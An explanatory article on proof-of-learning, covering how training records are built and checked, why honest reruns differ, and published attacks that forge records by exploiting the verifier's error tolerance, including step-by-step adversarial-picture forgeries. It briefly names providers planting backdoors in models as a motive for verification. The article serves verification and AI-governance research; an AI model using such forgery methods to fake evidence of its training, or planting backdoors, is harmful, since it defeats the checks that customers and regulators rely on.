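# Proof-of-learning: how training records can be forged and what verification can catch

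## What a training record contains and what it is used to prove

A training record is a log that a developer keeps while training a neural network. It holds copies of the network saved at intervals, a list of the data used at each step, and the settings of the run. Developers already keep much of this so they can resume a run after a crash. In proof-of-learning, the developer gives the log to someone else as evidence of having trained the network. That person reruns some stretches of the training and compares the results with the saved copies. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea, and other researchers soon built false logs that pass the check and take less computation to produce than the training itself.

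The *prover*, who may be honest or dishonest, submits a training record, and the *verifier*, a trusted party, checks it. A *forger* is a prover who submits a false record designed to pass the verifier's checks. Most papers call such a record a *spoof*.

### How training changes the weights

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. Training starts from random weights and corrects them a little at a time, usually by some version of stochastic gradient descent. The program feeds in some examples and computes the loss L, a single number for how far the network's answers fall from the right ones. It then computes the gradient ∇L, which gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew. Moving each weight the opposite way lowers the loss:

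W(t+1) = W(t) − η∇L

W(t) is the set of all the weights after t steps, and η is the learning rate, a small number the developer chooses to control how far the weights move. Suppose a network had a single weight, now at 2, and the loss were (W − 5)². The gradient at 2 is −6, so with η = 0.1 the weight moves to 2.6, and the next step takes it to 3.08. Training a real network updates millions or billions of weights at once in the same way.

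The word "stochastic" refers to the random selection of data. Calculating the loss over the whole dataset at every step would take too much computation, so each step uses a *batch*, a small random selection of examples. One pass through the full dataset is an *epoch*. Jia and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on the 50,000 training pictures in the standard CIFAR-10 collection. With 128 pictures per batch, an epoch took 390 steps, and 200 epochs took 78,000.

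Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list other sources of randomness in training: the starting weights, the shuffling of the data, random distortions of the examples, and techniques such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. A program makes all these choices with a pseudo-random number generator, which starts from a number called the *random seed*. The same seed in the same generator gives the same choices, but generators differ. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, point out that an ordinary processor, an Nvidia GPU (the graphics chip on which most training runs) and an Apple GPU produce three different sequences from one seed. An outsider who knows only the seed may therefore be unable to work out which examples went into which batch, so it is safer to record the batches too.

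A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of all the weights at one step. Jia and colleagues' record contains checkpoints taken at regular intervals, the index numbers of the examples in every batch, a short fingerprint of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate, network architecture and loss function. A verifier restarting from a checkpoint sometimes needs more than the weights. The popular optimiser AdamW, for instance, carries running averages of past gradients from step to step, and *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) has the prover store those too.

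OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights from the company Gensyn, has a sizable training record. Donaghy and colleagues published its full training text, the training code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and fingerprints of the model's state at each step.

### Why two honest runs disagree

A verifier who has a checkpoint, the next batch and the update rule should be able to compute the next weights exactly. This often fails on ordinary hardware because computers round numbers.

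Single precision, a common format, stores each number in 32 bits, which is enough for about seven significant digits. Near 100,000,000, the numbers it can represent are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000 after rounding. The order of additions can therefore change the result even when every step is computed correctly. For example, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1.

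A training step consists largely of long sums, and a GPU splits each one among thousands of threads that work in parallel. In some routines, each thread adds its part to a running total as soon as it finishes. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) explains that these atomic additions happen in whatever order the threads arrive, so even one machine can produce different results when it repeats a computation. Results can differ between machines for other reasons. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, describe how GPU models with different numbers of computing units divide the same multiplication differently, and how differences in memory speed also change the order of operations. Some of the differences come from the chips' own arithmetic. The matrix units in Nvidia's GPUs combine partial sums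 in ways that are officially undocumented and that differ between generations, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). *Hawkeye* (2026) treats the order of operations, which is a matter of software, and the design of the chip as separate sources of noise.

The differences are tiny at first. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) shuffled lists of a million numbers and added them up again in double precision, a finer format than most training uses, and the totals changed by roughly a trillionth. Summers and Dinneen measured a difference of 0.003% in the output of one neural-network operation. But each training step starts from the weights that the last one produced, so the discrepancies compound. According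 to *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), Summers and Dinneen also found that changing a single bit in the starting weights leads to a vastly different final model.

Shanmugavelu and colleagues trained a small network 1,000 times on identical inputs, for ten epochs each time. They had removed every source of randomness except one operation that relies on atomic additions, yet every run produced a different set of weights. All the models reached a similar loss, so none was obviously worse than the others.

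How far apart do such runs end up? Jia and colleagues write the noise into the update rule as an extra random term:

W(t+1) = W(t) − η∇L + z(t)

The *reproduction error* is the distance between the recorded weights and the weights obtained by rerunning training from a recorded checkpoint. It can be compared with the distance between two models trained independently, with different starting weights and different batches. In tests on CIFAR-10, rerunning one step at a time gave an error of about 0.001 of that distance. Rerunning all of training from the same starting weights, with the same batches in the same order, gave 0.955, so an honest rerun ended nearly as far from the original as an independently trained model would have been.

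Fixing the random seed does not remove this noise, because it does not come from a random number generator. Srivastava and colleagues fixed the seed and the software version, turned on the software's deterministic mode, and still saw training diverge between three types of GPU. Engineers can remove the noise by making every chip add numbers in the same fixed order and round them the same way. Donaghy and colleagues did this, using about five times the usual amount of computation.

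Where the noise remains, the verifier checks short stretches of training. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) point out in *SciCheck* that a whole run has no single correct result to recompute, but a few steps from a known state with known batches come out the same up to rounding. The verifier restarts from one checkpoint, re-executes the steps to the next, and accepts if the reproduction error stays below a *tolerance*, written δ. Choosing δ requires measuring the noise, which does not follow one standard pattern. Shanmugavelu and colleagues found that the errors in a sum formed a bell curve under one method of parallel addition but not under another. If δ is too small, the verifier rejects honest provers, but any excess over the real noise makes forgery easier.

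### Tying a record to a party and a date

Every scheme uses four tools from cryptography. A *hash* is a short string computed from a file by a standard formula. Any change to the file gives an unrelated string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A *signature* is a value that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given file and that anyone can check with the matching public key. A *commitment* is a published value, usually a hash, that binds a party to data it has not yet revealed. A *timestamp* is evidence, from a trusted service or a public ledger, that a value existed by a given time.

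A developer with a private dataset can publish only the hashes of its batches and reveal the batches if a verifier asks. (Jia and colleagues call these hashes "signatures" of the data.) The developer can't substitute an invented batch later, because its hash would not match. Committing to records in advance also makes spot checks harder to cheat. In the scheme of Su and colleagues, the prover commits to its checkpoints before anyone draws the stretches of training to audit. A prover who knew the draw in advance could train those stretches honestly and make up the rest. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) link the entries of the record into a signed chain in which each entry depends on the one before, so a later edit to any entry breaks the chain.

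Hashes, signatures and timestamps don't show that any training took place, because a forger can add them to an invented log as easily as to a real one. A verifier also can't simply rerun the training and compare a hash of the resulting weights with the prover's hash, because rounding noise alone makes the two differ. Srivastava and colleagues note that this comparison fails every time unless someone removes the noise first. Otherwise the verifier has to see the recorded weights and measure how far they are from the rerun's weights.

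### The claims a record may support

People want training records for different reasons, and the reasons call for different evidence.

In an ownership dispute, a training record is used to prove who trained the model. Someone steals a model, or copies one that its maker released, and both parties then say they trained it. The thief has the final weights but not the training steps that produced them, and Jia and colleagues imagine a legal body asking each side for a record of those steps. They count a false record as a dishonest spoof only if it takes less work than the original training, since a thief who has to do as much work as the owner gains nothing from the theft. Ownership also depends on who had the model first, so the record's date matters as well as its contents.

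A customer who pays for outsourced training wants to know that *each step was computed correctly*. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of an education start-up that pays a provider to adapt a large language model to its own teaching material. The provider might cut the training short to save money, slip in misinformation, or plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave on certain inputs. Nobody disputes who did the work, and a provider can spend a great deal of computing power and still deliver something other than what the customer ordered. Nguyen and colleagues want the same assurance for science, where one researcher reports a training run and another has to decide whether to believe it.

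A regulator needs the record to prove that a model was trained on the declared data and no other. Rules might forbid certain training material, such as texts on writing cyber-exploits, or cap the total amount. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) named this task proof-of-training-data and set a stricter standard for it. A protocol must withstand any computationally feasible forgery, however expensive, because a developer with something to hide from a government may be willing to spend more on forgery than on training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) sketches how inspection might work between parties who distrust each other. The verifier holds only hashes of the weights and data, and a computing cluster that both sides trust reruns the checks. This lets the verifier test the authenticated record against the agreed rules without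 seeing the developer's secrets.

The hard part is proving that the developer used no other data. Liu and Sharma distinguish queries about whether a sample was in the training data from queries about whether it was absent. A developer can show that a document was used by pointing to the step that used it, but showing that it was not used means accounting for every step, and an undeclared batch could be in any stretch that the verifier did not rerun. Choi and colleagues concede that a practical check will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the true one in only a few examples. This is a serious limitation because, as Donaghy and colleagues point out, a few examples can be enough to plant a backdoor.

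A check may settle one of these claims and leave the others open. For example, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps, record them faithfully, and present the stolen weights as a lucky random start. Every recorded step would be correct, but the thief's claim to have done the work would be false. Conversely, Su and colleagues note that a provider hired to train a model can use plausible data and preserve any hidden mark that proves ownership while still skipping part of the computation. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists the verification of training data and proof of learning as separate open problems. Choi and colleagues, however, argue that a valid proof of training data would also serve as a proof-of-learning. The reverse does not hold, and they acknowledge that their own tools are heuristics without a proof of robustness.

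### How this differs from proof-of-work

Jia and colleagues drew partly on *proof-of-work*, an older way for one party to show another that it has done some computation. The cryptographers Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor introduced it as a defence against floods of unwanted requests to email and network services. If a sender must solve a small puzzle for each message, sending a million messages takes a lot of computation. Bitcoin uses the same method, requiring a miner to find a number that, hashed together with a block of transactions, gives a result with enough leading zeros. Finding the number takes a huge number of attempts, but checking it takes only one hash, and the answer is either right or wrong.

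A model's final weights do not by themselves show how they were produced. Without cryptographic proofs, which Su and colleagues consider still to require too much computation for routine large-scale training, a verifier has to check a training step by repeating it. Regularly repeating every step is impractical, since Choi and colleagues note that a government doing so would need as much computing power for audits as all AI developers together use for training. The verifier therefore reruns only a sample, and the results match the record approximately, whereas a Bitcoin node gets an exact match.

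The puzzles also differ in what a cheat has to do. With a good hash function, nobody knows a faster method than trying numbers, so a valid answer is evidence of the work. Jia and colleagues argued that computing gradient descent backwards, from the final weights to a plausible random start, takes at least as much computation as training forwards. They also required that no other strategy take less computation than training, including fabricating an invalid record that passes verification. That is a much broader claim to establish, because a fabricated record does not have to retrace any real training. Its checkpoints only have to fall within δ of the verifier's results on the steps the verifier chooses to rerun.

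## How the original proof-of-learning scheme works

Jia and colleagues designed their scheme to leave training unchanged and only require the prover to log more than usual. The difficulty of forging a record therefore has to come from the behaviour of ordinary gradient descent and the checks the verifier runs afterwards.

### Two cost requirements and four kinds of forgery

Write C(train), C(verify) and C(forge) for the average cost, in computation and storage, of training the model, checking its record and producing a false record. The scheme has to satisfy two inequalities:

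C(verify) ≤ C(train) and C(train) ≤ C(forge)

A verifier who reruns only part of the training almost automatically meets the first requirement. The second requirement is the security claim, which covers every strategy a forger might use.

The original scheme assumes a well-informed forger, who has the stolen model's final weights and knows its architecture, loss function, optimiser and settings such as the learning rate. The forger also has the complete training dataset and may modify it. The forger lacks the random elements of the original run, namely the starting weights, the order of the batches, the random seeds and the rounding noise of the owner's hardware. Without these, the forger can't reproduce the owner's checkpoints simply by repeating the training.

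The paper distinguishes four things that such a forger might try to produce.

| Kind of forgery | What the forger produces | Are all the recorded steps genuine training steps? |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining-based | The owner's own record, recreated exactly | Yes |
| Stochastic | A different record that ends in the same final weights | Yes |
| Structurally correct | A false record that passes the checks anyway | No |
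| Distillation-based | A record for a modified copy of the model that performs equally well | Yes |

A structurally correct forgery has all the right parts in the right format, but some of its checkpoints don't follow from the ones before them. It can succeed only against a verifier who tolerates errors or skips steps, and the verifier in this scheme does both.

### Creating the record

Jia and colleagues write the record as (W, I, H, A), where W is the checkpoints, I the batch indices, H the data hashes and A the auxiliary settings. The prover fills in all four during training.

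1. Draw random starting weights and note the method, or load the weights of an existing model.
2. At the start of each epoch, shuffle the dataset into S batches.
3. At each step, update the weights and store the batch's index numbers, its hash and the current settings.
4. Save the weights whenever the step number is a multiple of k, the *checkpoint interval*. Leave the entry empty at all other steps.
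5. After the last epoch, encrypt the whole record with the verifier's public key and sign the result with the prover's private key.

Encryption keeps everyone except the verifier from copying the record. The prover can also timestamp the record or post it on a public ledger, so a thief can't claim to have published it first.

The software that Jia and colleagues released is simpler than the scheme in their paper. It computes one hash for the whole dataset instead of one per batch, and it doesn't encrypt, sign or timestamp anything. It tests how well re-execution works, but establishing who had a model first requires other tools.

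### Checking where training started

The verifier checks the signature, decrypts the record and then examines the starting weights. These need a separate check because rerunning training steps can't expose a thief who passes off stolen weights as a random initialization.

Developers draw random starting weights from a handful of standard distributions, usually a bell curve or a flat distribution centred on zero, with a width that depends on the size of the layer. The prover must name one from a public list. The verifier then applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard way to check whether a set of numbers came from a given distribution, to each layer of the network. For every value x, the test compares F_n(x), the share of the layer's weights that lie below x, with F(x), the share that the named distribution predicts. It uses the largest gap between them:

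D = max |F_n(x) − F(x)|

The verifier uses D to calculate a p-value, the probability that weights drawn from the named distribution would show a gap at least this large. It rejects the record if any layer's p-value falls below a chosen level, which was 0.01 in the experiments.

Jia and colleagues found that ResNet-20 failed the test after only seven training steps on average. ResNet-50, a deeper network trained to sort the CIFAR-100 pictures into 100 categories, failed after one step. Both networks still classified pictures barely better than chance when they failed.

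Honest provers can also fail this test. ResNet-20 has about 20 layers, and 20 independent tests at the 0.01 level reject a truly random start with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The paper corrects for multiple tests only where the layers are not independent. A prover can avoid the problem by testing the initial weights before training and drawing new ones if the test fails. The test depends only on the distribution of values in a layer, so a forger can rearrange the values within that layer without changing D.

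Many developers start from an already trained model, whose weights would always fail the test. The prover then has to supply a second record showing how those weights were produced. If that training also started from an earlier model, the prover needs a third record, and so on back to a random start. Jia and colleagues call this a *chain of trust*. The verifier keeps a list of records it has already accepted, so it needs to check a popular base model only once. But a developer who builds on somebody else's weights depends on that party having kept a record.

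The chance of a wrongful rejection also grows with the length of the chain. If each honest record passes with probability 0.99, a chain of ten such records passes with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. According to the paper, this limits the method for long chains.

### Choosing which steps to rerun

The verifier next measures the distance between each checkpoint and the one before it, which takes only subtraction. This distance is the size of the *update*, the change in the weights over k steps. In every epoch the verifier picks the Q largest updates, a rule known as *top-Q checking*. For each one, it obtains the recorded batches, compares them with their hashes and re-executes the k steps. The verifier rejects the whole record if any reproduction error is above δ.

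The verifier checks the largest updates because they are where a forger's shortcuts are likely to show. Developers choose learning rates that keep each step small, since large steps overshoot the minimum of the loss. A forger who wants to save work has to get from a random start to the stolen weights in fewer steps than the owner took, and so must make at least one large update.

Jia and colleagues tested the rule on a record made by joining two honest pieces. They treated a fully trained model as the stolen one and trained it for one more epoch to produce the end of the record. They then trained a new model from random weights for a while to produce the beginning. The combined record starts from properly random weights and ends in a good model, and its only false step is the jump from the new model to the stolen one.

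That jump was about as large as the distance between two unrelated models and much larger than any honest update. With a checkpoint at every step, the verifier could therefore catch it by checking only the largest update in each epoch, or 200 training steps for a 200-epoch record. A verifier that picked 200 of the 78,000 steps at random would have had a 1 in 390 chance of checking the false one. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) concluded in their blog post *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* that checking the one or two largest updates per epoch would expose all the forgeries they had tried.

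The original paper describes how a forger could exploit the fact that the verifier checks only the Q largest updates in each epoch. The forger trains honestly for Q steps per epoch at an enormous learning rate, so that these genuine steps produce the largest updates and use up all the checks. Jia and colleagues suggest a larger Q, some extra random checks, or regular tests of the model's accuracy, which the high-learning-rate steps would probably ruin. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) later presented a working attack on top-Q checking.

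### Setting the tolerance

The tolerance δ has to be larger than the rounding noise of an honest run and smaller than the distance between models that have nothing to do with each other. For the second quantity, Jia and colleagues use the distance between two independently trained models with the same architecture, dataset and type of random start. Its average over several pairs is the *reference distance* d_ref. The tolerance must then satisfy

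largest honest reproduction error < δ < d_ref

The distance between two sets of weights can be measured in several ways. The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The ℓ1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences, the ℓ∞ distance is the largest absolute difference, and cosine distance compares only the directions of the two sets of weights. For ResNet-20, d_ref was 71.4 in ℓ2 distance. Rerunning one step at a time gave an error of about 0.07, or 0.001 of d_ref, so the permitted values of δ span a factor of about a thousand.

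Jia and colleagues suggest several ways to choose δ within this range. In the paper, they propose using the average size of a few updates during training, and add that a law might prescribe acceptable values. In their blog post, they set δ two orders of magnitude below d_ref, which for ResNet-20 would be about 0.7. The two rules can give quite different results. Under the first, δ is as large as a typical update, so a forger can record a checkpoint identical to the last one, and the verifier's rerun will often land within δ of it. Fang and colleagues later showed that loose tolerances let forged records pass verification.

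A tight tolerance can make the verifier reject honest provers, because one failed check invalidates the whole record. With 200 epochs and Q = 5, the verifier makes 1,000 checks. If an honest update passes each check with probability 0.999, and the checks are independent, all of them succeed with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the verifier would reject nearly two in three honest provers. δ therefore has to exceed the largest error in an honest run, not just the typical one.

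The software released by Jia and colleagues uses a much looser tolerance than the blog post. Its default δ is 10 in ℓ2 distance, which is 14% of d_ref for ResNet-20. Some of this slack is probably necessary, since checkpoints are 100 steps apart by default and noise builds up with each step. The software also flips and crops the training pictures at random without fixing a seed, so a verifier who runs it trains on slightly different pictures from the prover. This adds an error unrelated to rounding.

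How fast the error grows with k depends on the network. For ResNet-20, the software's deterministic mode, which forbids some operations that vary from run to run, reduced the error of a full rerun from 0.955 to 0.569 of d_ref. For ResNet-50, Jia and colleagues measured an error of 0.002 with a checkpoint at every step and 0.815 over the whole run. Deterministic mode made no difference to the full-run error (0.816). It also slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point.

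Saving checkpoints more often worked better. With one checkpoint per epoch, which many developers save anyway, the error for ResNet-20 stayed below the error that the deterministic mode produced over the whole run, without slowing training or reducing accuracy. The learning rate had little effect on the error until it reached 1, where training becomes unstable.

The paper lists successful verification on different hardware among its goals, but it has no table comparing different types of machine. A verifier rarely owns the same chips as the prover, and a tolerance δ calibrated on one machine may be too small for a record made on another. Checkpoints were saved in 16-bit numbers, which take half the storage of the usual 32-bit ones. The paper describes the extra error as minimal but gives no figure.

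### What storage and checking cost

Training ResNet-20, which has about 270,000 weights, for 200 epochs of 390 steps takes 78,000 steps. Saving a checkpoint every 10 steps produces a record of 7,800 checkpoints. At 4 bytes per weight, each checkpoint takes 1.08 MB, and the full record takes about 8.4 GB. That is about 55 times the size of the CIFAR-10 training images, which take up about 154 MB uncompressed.

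These figures count the weights alone. The software by Jia and colleagues also saves the state of the optimiser, which in their runs includes one running average for every weight, and this roughly doubles the total. Saving in 16-bit numbers would halve it again. In general the record takes up

(E × S / k) × |W|

where E is the number of epochs, S the number of steps per epoch and |W| the size of one checkpoint. The authors would have liked a proof of constant size, but this one grows with the length of the training run.

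Language models require much more storage. OPEN-1B has 1.6 billion weights, so at 4 bytes per weight, each checkpoint takes 6.4 GB and 7,800 checkpoints take 50 TB. A model with a trillion weights would need 4 TB per checkpoint and 31 petabytes for 7,800 checkpoints. If the prover also stored the two running averages that the AdamW optimiser keeps for each weight, the record would take up about 94 petabytes.

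With k = 10, each epoch of 390 steps contains 39 updates, and with Q = 5 the verifier reruns only the five largest. That is 50 steps per epoch, or 12.8% of the original computation, and 10,000 steps over the whole record. The verifier still needs all 7,800 checkpoints to identify the largest updates.

A prover can save space by choosing a larger k, but then each check takes longer. At k = 390, the ResNet-20 record shrinks to 200 checkpoints and 216 MB. Each epoch is then a single update, and the verifier has to rerun the whole epoch to check it. With the released software's default settings, k = 100 and Q = 2, the verifier already reruns at least 200 of the 390 steps in each epoch.

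Checking also exposes the training data, because the verifier needs the actual examples for every step it reruns. Jia and colleagues assume that each example is equally likely to fall within the checked part of an epoch, which gives a probability of Qk/S. The probability that the verifier sees a given example at least once over E epochs is then

1 − (1 − Qk/S)^E

In the worked example, Qk/S is 50/390, and the probability that a given picture stays hidden through all 200 epochs is about one in a trillion, so the verifier in effect receives the whole dataset. Even checking one step per epoch, the minimum possible, would reveal about 40% of it. If the run went through its data only once, the verifier would see just the 12.8% of examples in the steps it reran.

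A prover may not want to show private data to anyone. The paper suggests that the prover and verifier could use multi-party computation, a family of cryptographic methods for computing on data that neither side reveals to the other, but this would make checking more work.

### The argument from running training backwards

Why should forging cost as much as training? Jia and colleagues begin with the rounding noise z(t) and measure its effect by *entropy*, the average number of bits needed to say which of several possible outcomes occurred. Given the weights at one step, the only uncertainty about the next is the noise, so

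H(W(t+1) | W(t)) = H(z)

Each step adds the same amount of entropy, H(z), so the total after T steps is T × H(z). The number of possible training paths grows exponentially with this total. If the noise only chose between two equally likely results at each step, a run of 78,000 steps could follow 2^78,000 different paths. A forger trying to recreate the owner's exact record by retraining would have to follow the same path, so the authors consider this kind of forgery hopeless.

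A stochastic forgery needs only some valid path to the stolen weights. The forger could start from the end and work backwards, looking for weights W(t−1) from which one training step leads to W(t):

W(t−1) − η∇L(W(t−1)) = W(t)

Recovering earlier weights is easy for a network with a single weight and the loss (W − 5)². With η = 0.1, the forward step is W(t) = 0.8 W(t−1) + 1, so the backward step is W(t−1) = (W(t) − 1) / 0.8, which takes 3.08 back to 2.6 and then to 2. In a real network, the gradient depends on all the unknown earlier weights in a complicated way, and nobody has a formula for the solution. The forger has to guess W(t−1), compute the gradient there, see how far off the result is and guess again. Each guess takes about as much computation as a training step, so going backwards takes at least as much computation as going forwards over the same number of steps.

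An experiment on LeNet-5, a small network that recognises handwritten digits, tested whether a forger could take fewer, larger steps. A numerical equation solver inverted 50 steps in each of 35 runs. At learning rates above 0.0001, the error grew quickly after a few steps, and the resulting records were not valid. Every learning rate tested took at least ten times as many gradient computations as ordinary training.

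They also inverted 50 steps of the larger networks. In ℓ2 distance, the reproduction error was 0.048 of d_ref for ResNet-20 and 0.016 for ResNet-50, compared with 0.001 and 0.002 for honest single steps. A verifier with a tolerance of one hundredth of d_ref would reject both records. But in ℓ1 distance the error for ResNet-50 was only 0.005, which the same verifier would accept, so the verdict can depend on which distance the verifier uses. Even then, the forger would have to work backwards to initial weights that look random. When the researchers inverted a 50-step run all the way to its beginning, the resulting weights failed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test by a wide margin.

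The linear growth of entropy is a theorem, but it assumes that the noise at each step is independent and identically distributed, which Fang and colleagues call an oversimplification. If the prover and verifier removed the noise, as Gensyn did for OPEN-1B, H(z) would be zero and the theorem would not guarantee any growth. The only obstacle for a forger would then be not knowing the starting weights and the order of the batches.

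The theorem is also about the chance of hitting one particular path, while a stochastic forger can use any path that ends in the right place. A second theorem shows that the entropy of going backwards is at least as large as that of going forwards. It is strictly larger if several earlier sets of weights could have led to the same W(t), which the authors suspect is usually the case. But having many possible predecessors also gives the forger many acceptable answers, and entropy doesn't measure how much computation it takes to find one.

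Jia and colleagues conjecture that inverting a training run by numerically solving equations will always take at least as much computation as training, but they say they know of no way to prove it. Even if the conjecture holds, it covers only this method. Fang and colleagues argue that a general guarantee would require knowing whether a set of final weights determines a unique path back to the start of training, which is an open problem in learning theory.

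There remains the option of training forwards with the stolen weights as a target. A forger could add a term to the loss that penalises distance from those weights:

loss = L + d(W′, W_final)

where W′ is the forger's current set of weights. Training would then drift towards the stolen model. The verifier would notice, because the record has to state the loss function and this one refers to weights that supposedly don't exist yet. To hide the target, the forger would have to build its effect into the training examples, which the forger is allowed to modify. Jia and colleagues argue that gradient methods can't do this, since the distance term doesn't depend on the examples and its gradient with respect to them is zero. They also tried searching without gradients, and it took far more evaluations than the training itself. Both results concern examples that steer the weights towards a chosen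 target. A forger who needs only to stay within δ can aim for something easier, such as examples that barely move the weights at all.

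## Forgeries that exploit the error tolerance

A forger can pass the re-execution check by making every update so small that the verifier cannot tell a right result from a wrong one. Let g be the recorded update and g′ the update the verifier gets by rerunning the same k steps from the same checkpoint. The reproduction error ‖g − g′‖ can never exceed the sum of their lengths:

‖g − g′‖ ≤ ‖g‖ + ‖g′‖

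If the recorded update and the verifier's rerun of it both move the weights by less than half the tolerance δ, the error is below δ, whatever data the forger lists. With a tolerance of 0.7 for ResNet-20, suppose the recorded update moves the weights by 0.1 and the rerun moves them by 0.1 in the opposite direction. The results are only 0.2 apart, so the verifier still accepts the step.

Fang and colleagues point out that a forger can exploit a loose tolerance with larger updates too. The forger can choose data or settings that change the direction of the verifier's update, and the step still passes if its end point falls within δ of the recorded one. Tiny updates are the easiest case because the forger doesn't have to control their direction.

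To build a whole record this way, the forger needs a series of checkpoints from a random-looking start to the stolen weights, each less than δ from the one before. The forger can place them using only arithmetic. The recorded steps must also barely move the weights when the verifier reruns them, which the published attacks achieve by altering the data or lowering the learning rate.

### Altering the training pictures

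Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, forged proofs by altering the training data. Their method comes from research on adversarial examples, which are pictures changed too slightly to notice but enough to make a network misclassify them. A program produces one by computing how the loss depends on each pixel and changing the pixels accordingly, while the weights stay fixed. The original scheme lets a forger modify the training data, so the forger can submit altered pictures with matching hashes.

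Their Attack I trains a new model from random weights for a short while and then tries to reach the stolen weights in one jump. The forger adds noise R to the pictures X in the last batch and adjusts it to minimise

d(W − η∇L(X + R), W_final) + d(R, 0)

The first term is the distance from the stolen weights after one training step on the altered batch. The second term keeps the noise small. Measuring the distance after the step avoids the objection by Jia and colleagues that the distance doesn't depend on the examples. However, the forger has to compute a second derivative, because the formula already contains a gradient.

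Attack I performed badly. On CIFAR-10, the forged record had an ℓ2 error of 0.28 of d_ref, compared with 0.033 for an honest record that took about the same time to produce. On CIFAR-100, the errors were 0.66 and 0.33. Zhang and colleagues call the attack a strawman. Fang and colleagues couldn't make it converge. They also write that Zhang and colleagues never evaluated it, which overlooks these figures.

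Fang and colleagues explain the failure by counting dimensions. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, while an update to ResNet-20 has about 270,000. The pixel values are also whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the pictures can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible updates. But this count is for a single picture. A batch of 128 pictures has 393,216 adjustable values, more than the network has weights, so the dimensions alone don't rule out the attack for ResNet-20. The noise must also stay invisible, which greatly limits how those values can change. ResNet-50 has over 20 million weights, far more than the number of adjustable values in a whole batch.

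Attack II gives up the jump and tries to keep the weights still:

1. Choose starting weights that pass the statistical test but lie unusually close to the stolen ones.
2. Place checkpoints at equal distances on the straight line from the start to the stolen weights, each less than δ from the next.
3. For every step between two checkpoints, take a batch of real pictures and alter them until training on them hardly changes the weights.
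4. Compute hashes of the altered batches and enter them in the record.

A verifier who reruns an interval starts at one checkpoint, takes k steps and ends up close to that checkpoint. The next recorded checkpoint is less than δ from the first, so the interval passes as long as the drift during the rerun is smaller than the gap between that distance and δ.

The third step is much easier than finding a batch for Attack I. When a network classifies a picture correctly and with confidence, the loss is low and the gradient is usually small. The forger therefore only has to make the pictures easier for the network to classify, which resembles ordinary training except that the pixels change instead of the weights. On CIFAR-10, the average loss on a batch fell from 0.43 to 0.04, and the squared length of the gradient fell from 61.13 to 0.12. At a learning rate of 0.1, plain gradient descent would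 then move the weights by about 0.035 per step instead of 0.78. Zhang and colleagues report 10 adjustment rounds in their text but 20 in the caption to these measurements, a difference that affects how much computation the attack needs.

Attack III saves time by adjusting all k batches of an interval together. The forger computes every gradient at the first checkpoint, whereas the verifier will compute them one after another as the weights move. Since the weights hardly move, the two calculations nearly agree. If G and H are upper bounds on the first and second derivatives of the loss, the disagreement is at most

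η²GH(k − 1)(k − 2)/2

Zhang and colleagues report average values of 0.03 for the first derivative and 0.025 for the second. With k = 100 and a learning rate of 0.1, the formula gives about 0.036, or 0.05% of d_ref for ResNet-20. The bound requires the largest values of both derivatives, so this number is only an indication.

The experiments measured how long a forged record could be. With too few steps, each jump is so large that the forged record's errors exceed those of an honest record, while too many steps make forging slower than training. The checkpoints were always 100 steps apart.

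| Dataset and network | Steps in a successful Attack II | Steps in a successful Attack III |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 1,000 to 4,000 | 1,000 to 6,000 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 1,300 to 1,700 | 1,500 to 4,000 |
| Ten classes of ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 500 to 3,000 | 500 to 18,000 |

The honest runs on the two CIFAR collections took 78,000 steps, and the one on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, took 20,200. A forged record of 1,000 steps contains only ten hops. A verifier could demand more steps, but the ImageNet result shows that a forged record can be nearly as long as an honest one and still take less time to produce.

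A verifier who received two records for the same model could look for altered copies of the same pictures, so Zhang and colleagues split CIFAR-10 in half, trained the model on one half and forged its record from the other. The attack still worked. It also remained faster than training when the forger used a Tesla T4, the weakest of the four GPUs they tested, and the owner used the strongest, a Tesla V100. They also added noise to the intermediate checkpoints, more at the start and less near the end, so that the forged models improved at about the same pace as honest ones. This would defeat a verifier who tests accuracy along the way.

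They suggested two countermeasures. The first is for the verifier to use a larger δ early in training and a smaller one later, because honest errors shrink as the model converges, whereas their forged errors stayed level. They noted that a forger could get around this by spacing the later checkpoints more closely. The second is a cryptographic proof that the training program produced the final weights, which they considered secure but thought would take an overwhelming amount of computation.

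### The dispute over the verifier's settings

Several of the scheme's designers replied in a blog post, *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022). They objected that Zhang and colleagues had let the forger choose the checkpoint interval, k, which is the verifier's decision. When they reduced k from 100 to 10, the attack failed on CIFAR-100.

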